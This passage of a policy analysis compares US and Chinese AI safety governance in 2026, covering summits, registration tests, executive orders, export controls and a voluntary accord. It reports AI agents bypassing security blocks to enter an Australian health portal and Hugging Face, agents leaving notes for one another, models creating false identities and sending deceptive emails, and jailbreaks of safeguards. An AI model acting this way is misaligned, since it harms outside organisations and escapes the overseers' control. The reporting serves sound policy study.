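China's response in Shenzhen was mild. Neither official Chinese account of the meeting records a complaint about chips, whereas Xi protested directly to Biden about export controls at Woodside in 2023, according to the readout of that meeting. This time he asked only that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on trade, though he had criticised protectionism in his speech the day before, according to BigGo Finance. As host, Xi had good reason to avoid a public quarrel, so his restraint doesn't show that Beijing accepts the rule. Analysts expected the new curbs to test the fragile détente, according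 to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The timing also supports the view that Beijing does not make AI safety talks conditional on access to chips. Xi asked Trump to coordinate on AI risks three days after Washington announced the new restrictions. Washington likewise offered to compare safety tests with China while cutting China's supply of computing power.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

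In September the two governments had scheduled the next exchange in their AI dialogue for November. By 17 November they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Neither the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, and they don't show whether officials met later in the month. Since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, either government could count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. That would satisfy the September timetable, but an hour that also covered Taiwan, Iran and soybeans would leave little time to compare test methods.

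Reports about the incident channel also conflict. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who leads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood the channel was already running. Five weeks later Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Bessent is the better source, because his government is building the channel and he first proposed it. Rudd may have heard about an interim contact between officials.

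The governments have not said publicly who staffs the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what a government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that.

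An incident in Australia shows why the trigger is hard to define. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got around a security block and entered a government health data portal. The CCTV programme reported that OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

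If the portal had been Chinese, no warning could have been sent through the channel in June or July, because nobody knew about the intrusion. In August OpenAI would have known, but the US government might not have. Once it knew, its officials would have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known harm to patients was "serious". A useful rule would therefore need a deadline for companies to report to their own governments and a threshold for governments to warn each other.

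### The Miami summit in December

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 in mid-December, when the United States hosts the Group of 20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss mostly trade. They have yet to complete the tariff cuts they discussed in September, and their tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that they had already agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters still treated its future as a topic for the Miami meeting.

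Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". The most useful result for AI would be a modest one, a sentence on human involvement in military decisions in both governments' accounts, like the nuclear sentence after Lima. It would show that China accepts the agreement Bessent described, and which of his phrases it accepts.

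## Whether each government's rules for its own AI developers match its statements

A government can easily promise that AI will stay under human control if it never makes its own developers keep the promise. Xi's White House sentence required nothing of Chinese companies, and China's 2021 ethics norms, which include a right to stop AI systems, carry no penalties. Trump's refusal to put brakes on AI, in turn, means less than it appears to if his officials sometimes hold models back. Comparing each government's statements with its domestic rules therefore requires checking whether developers must obey each rule and whether it concerns people's ability to correct or stop a model.

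### What Chinese developers must do before release

China's main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the internet regulator and six other agencies put into force on 15 August 2023. Companies offering the public a service that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The measures prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

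A technical document of February 2024 turned these duties into tests. It came from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the state standards body for cybersecurity. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks:

- eight kinds of politically or socially forbidden content
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets
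- seven violations of individuals' rights
- two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive fields such as medicine

A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but a company that ignored such requirements would have trouble registering.

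Loss of control is not among the 31 risks. The 2024 document does ask providers to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it includes no test for this. A developer therefore cannot fail registration because its agents ignore an order to stop, although it can fail because its chatbot discusses forbidden politics.

The 2023 measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and spreading it and to retrain the model. Regulators can also order a company to suspend its service. The state can therefore stop a service in an emergency, but nobody has to show beforehand that the underlying model would obey. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so the measures would not have covered a similar accident at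 a Chinese laboratory.

Other Chinese texts come closer to the subject but are weaker or narrower.

| Text | Must developers obey it? | Does it concern correcting or stopping a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology ethics review rules, December 2023 | Yes | Partly. Outside experts must re-examine research on highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk |
| AI Safety Commitments by 17 Chinese companies, December 2024 | No | Only indirectly, through promises of safety teams and testing |
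| China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 | No, it has no regulatory power | It supports research and talks with foreign safety institutes |
| Party recommendations of October 2025 for the 2026–2030 five-year plan | No, they guide officials | No. They call for better laws, application rules and ethical standards on AI |
| Draft rules on chatbots that imitate people, December 2025 | Not as a draft | Only within a conversation. Staff would take over when a user threatened suicide |
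| Cybersecurity Law amendment, in force since 1 January 2026 | The law is binding, but its article on AI gives tasks to the state | No. It promises risk monitoring and safety supervision in general terms |

The Cybersecurity Law amendment has the highest legal rank in the table but is among the least specific entries. Its article on AI provides for supervision in the same passage as state support for algorithms, training data and computing power. Regulators could later use it as a basis for detailed rules on frontier models.

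### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials and experts have discussed loss of control most directly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary for developers. TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), TC260 wrote it to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and based it on the familiar principles of a "people-centered approach" and "developing AI for good".

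TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which applies mainly to private companies, lists the risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. That risk is much closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than anything in Xi's speeches.

The committee published version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025 and added a principle that pairs "trustworthy applications" with the prevention of loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". He wrote in a commentary on the internet regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). He thought the framework protected humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

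*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models. Sheehan and Singer considered the framework the fullest account yet of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, but noted that the Communist Party's focus on "information content" remained as strong as ever.

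Version 2.0 contains technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Developers are not legally required to follow them. The internet regulator released the text in Chinese and English and hoped it would advance cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms", according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Foreign governments were therefore part of the intended audience, which somewhat supports the suspicion that the text is partly for show. However, TC260 also writes the standards that regulators use in registration, so it could fairly easily turn a recommendation into a requirement.

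### The American reporting rule and its repeal

The United States had a binding federal rule on frontier models for about 15 months. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

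Biden's executive order defined dangerous models to include those that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order was binding, and it came a year before TC260 addressed loss of control in a voluntary Chinese document. But it only required companies to report to the government, so a developer could have disclosed that its model evaded oversight in tests and then released it anyway.

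With a threshold based on computing power, a company knows before training whether the rule applies, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that algorithms become more efficient and that developers can make a model much more capable with further training that uses too little computing power to reach the threshold.

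Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, continued to test models before release, but only with the developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it early access since 2024, and many other leading laboratories later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market research group in Florida.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers above that threshold must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in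 cite the act to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Of the Chinese and US rules compared here, the act comes closest to a binding duty on loss of control, though it too requires disclosure rather than an off switch.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the main American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

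Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order bars reading these provisions as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, saw this as a compromise between the administration's dislike of regulation and its recognition that it could not stay uninvolved.

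The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute it cites generally requires intent, so it applies much more readily to a criminal who tells an AI agent to steal data than to a company whose agents attack someone without instructions.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much stronger step when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two versions of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended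 both for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that the danger was small because several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. The company still trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

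The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision.

For 19 days, a US government order kept one of the world's most capable models away from nearly all its users. This was a drastic use of state power by a government that says it will not restrain AI. But officials were concerned that people might misuse the model, not that people had lost control of it. They also did not order a shutdown; Anthropic shut the models down because it had no other way to exclude foreigners.

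### Whether the result is a licensing system

The June intervention also affected OpenAI's next release. On 26 June the company limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration gave "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE.

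In early August officials presented the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered to a handful of companies. They do not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from people familiar with the process:

- It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition.
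- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions.
- During the review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model.
- Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be exempt.

The limit on employees' access is a real restraint because it would reduce a company's use of a powerful model before outsiders have tested it, but its timing is a weakness. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face incident to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A government that first examines a model just before launch would miss months of such behaviour.

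Because the framework exempts downloadable models, it also leaves out most leading Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Adam Conner wrote the August analysis for the Center for American Progress, a research institute close to the Democratic Party. He argues that these steps amount to licensing in all but name, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's product offline cannot treat the next official request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with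 other governments.

Conner opposes the administration politically, but others who share little of his politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the June export controls in similar terms. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

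There are reasons not to call this licensing. A licence normally requires a law, and Just Security argued after the June order that courts would quickly block any permit system without a statutory basis. Export controls have a statutory basis, but they govern foreigners' access, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The administration has also not permanently blocked the release of any of these models.

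Still, Conner is right that in June, makers of the strongest closed models needed the government's approval in practice before they could sell freely. Unlike a normal licensing system, this arrangement gave applicants no published criteria and no way to appeal against a refusal. Conner wants Congress to add both, and he considers the proposed FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act early attempts at suitable legislation.

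### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three days after he ruled out brakes on AI, Trump published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

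1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

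This is closer to the technical meaning of human control than the June order, which covers what criminals could do with a capable model. The clause on unintended hacking is plainly a response to the summer's accidents, and monitoring during training would cover models that the public never sees. But the published summaries don't mention any requirement that people be able to halt a model, or any result that would require a company to stop training.

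The companies also choose their own auditors, who report to the board. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the practices and that such safeguards do not always work. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face break-in bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors may report one another's failures, but each could also stay silent for fear that its own will be reported next. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

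### What developers do in practice

Comparing what American and Chinese developers do shows a different gap than comparing what their governments ask of them. For the AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had a panel of eight experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing.

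| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C |
| xAI | US | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | US | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

Three American companies are clearly ahead in the index, but Meta and xAI received the same grade as Z.ai and DeepSeek. National rules cannot explain the gap among the American companies, since all five worked under the same federal rules. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may underrate a Chinese company that tests carefully and publishes little.

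US and Chinese developers differ sharply in what they disclose. METR counted 12 companies worldwide that had published policies for severe risks from frontier models by December 2025, none from mainland China. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for such risks in July 2025, but it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When its testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow instructions an attacker had planted. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and the models are now old, but the differences are too large to dismiss. They also show that China's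 registration tests measure little of a model's resistance to attackers, which is part of keeping a system under its operator's control.

Better American policies did not prevent the accidents of 2026. In cybersecurity tests that July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. The figure therefore doesn't show how often customers would see anything similar. OpenAI staff had warned about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to company emails obtained by The New York Times.

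### The mismatch in each direction

The objection that promises are easy to make is strongest against China when one compares how quickly it acted on different risks. Less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China had binding rules on what such chatbots may produce. Since 2021, its official ethics norms have asked for AI to remain under human control, but five years later its most detailed texts on loss of control are still recommendations.

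Chinese regulators have a partial excuse, since they had decades of experience with censorship, but there is no agreed test for whether a very capable model will resist being stopped. Developers can be required to report loss-of-control incidents without such a test, though, as California's law shows. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, so it could extend that duty to AI developers without slowing them much.

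However, China's statements have shaped its technical advice to its own companies. Xi's 2023 initiative led TC260 to write a framework within a year, and TC260's experts made loss of control more prominent in the next version. Chinese officials would have had little reason to develop this advice if the promise were only for foreigners. The evidence is consistent with a government that takes the danger seriously enough to study it but is not yet willing to impose costs on its industry.

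The United States has the opposite mismatch, with actions stricter than its statements. In September, Trump ruled out putting brakes on AI, although his administration had kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days and GPT-5.6 on limited release for 12. These short delays show that his officials will hold back a model when they believe it threatens national security, but not whether he would accept a longer delay.

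A practice that a government does not admit to is still a weak substitute for a rule. Officials can drop it without telling anyone, or use it to favour a friendly company. Conner fears that they could also secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, which would bring the American system closer to China's. Other governments can't match the standard if they are not allowed to read it.

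That last problem affects Bessent's offer to exchange methods for testing models before release. The American test of hacking ability is classified, so his officials would first have to decide how much of it to show a rival. Chinese officials could describe their registration tests much more freely, but those tests mostly measure what a chatbot says. To compare ways of keeping people in control of AI, both sides would need a test that neither requires at home, in which an operator orders a working agent to stop and an outsider records whether it does.
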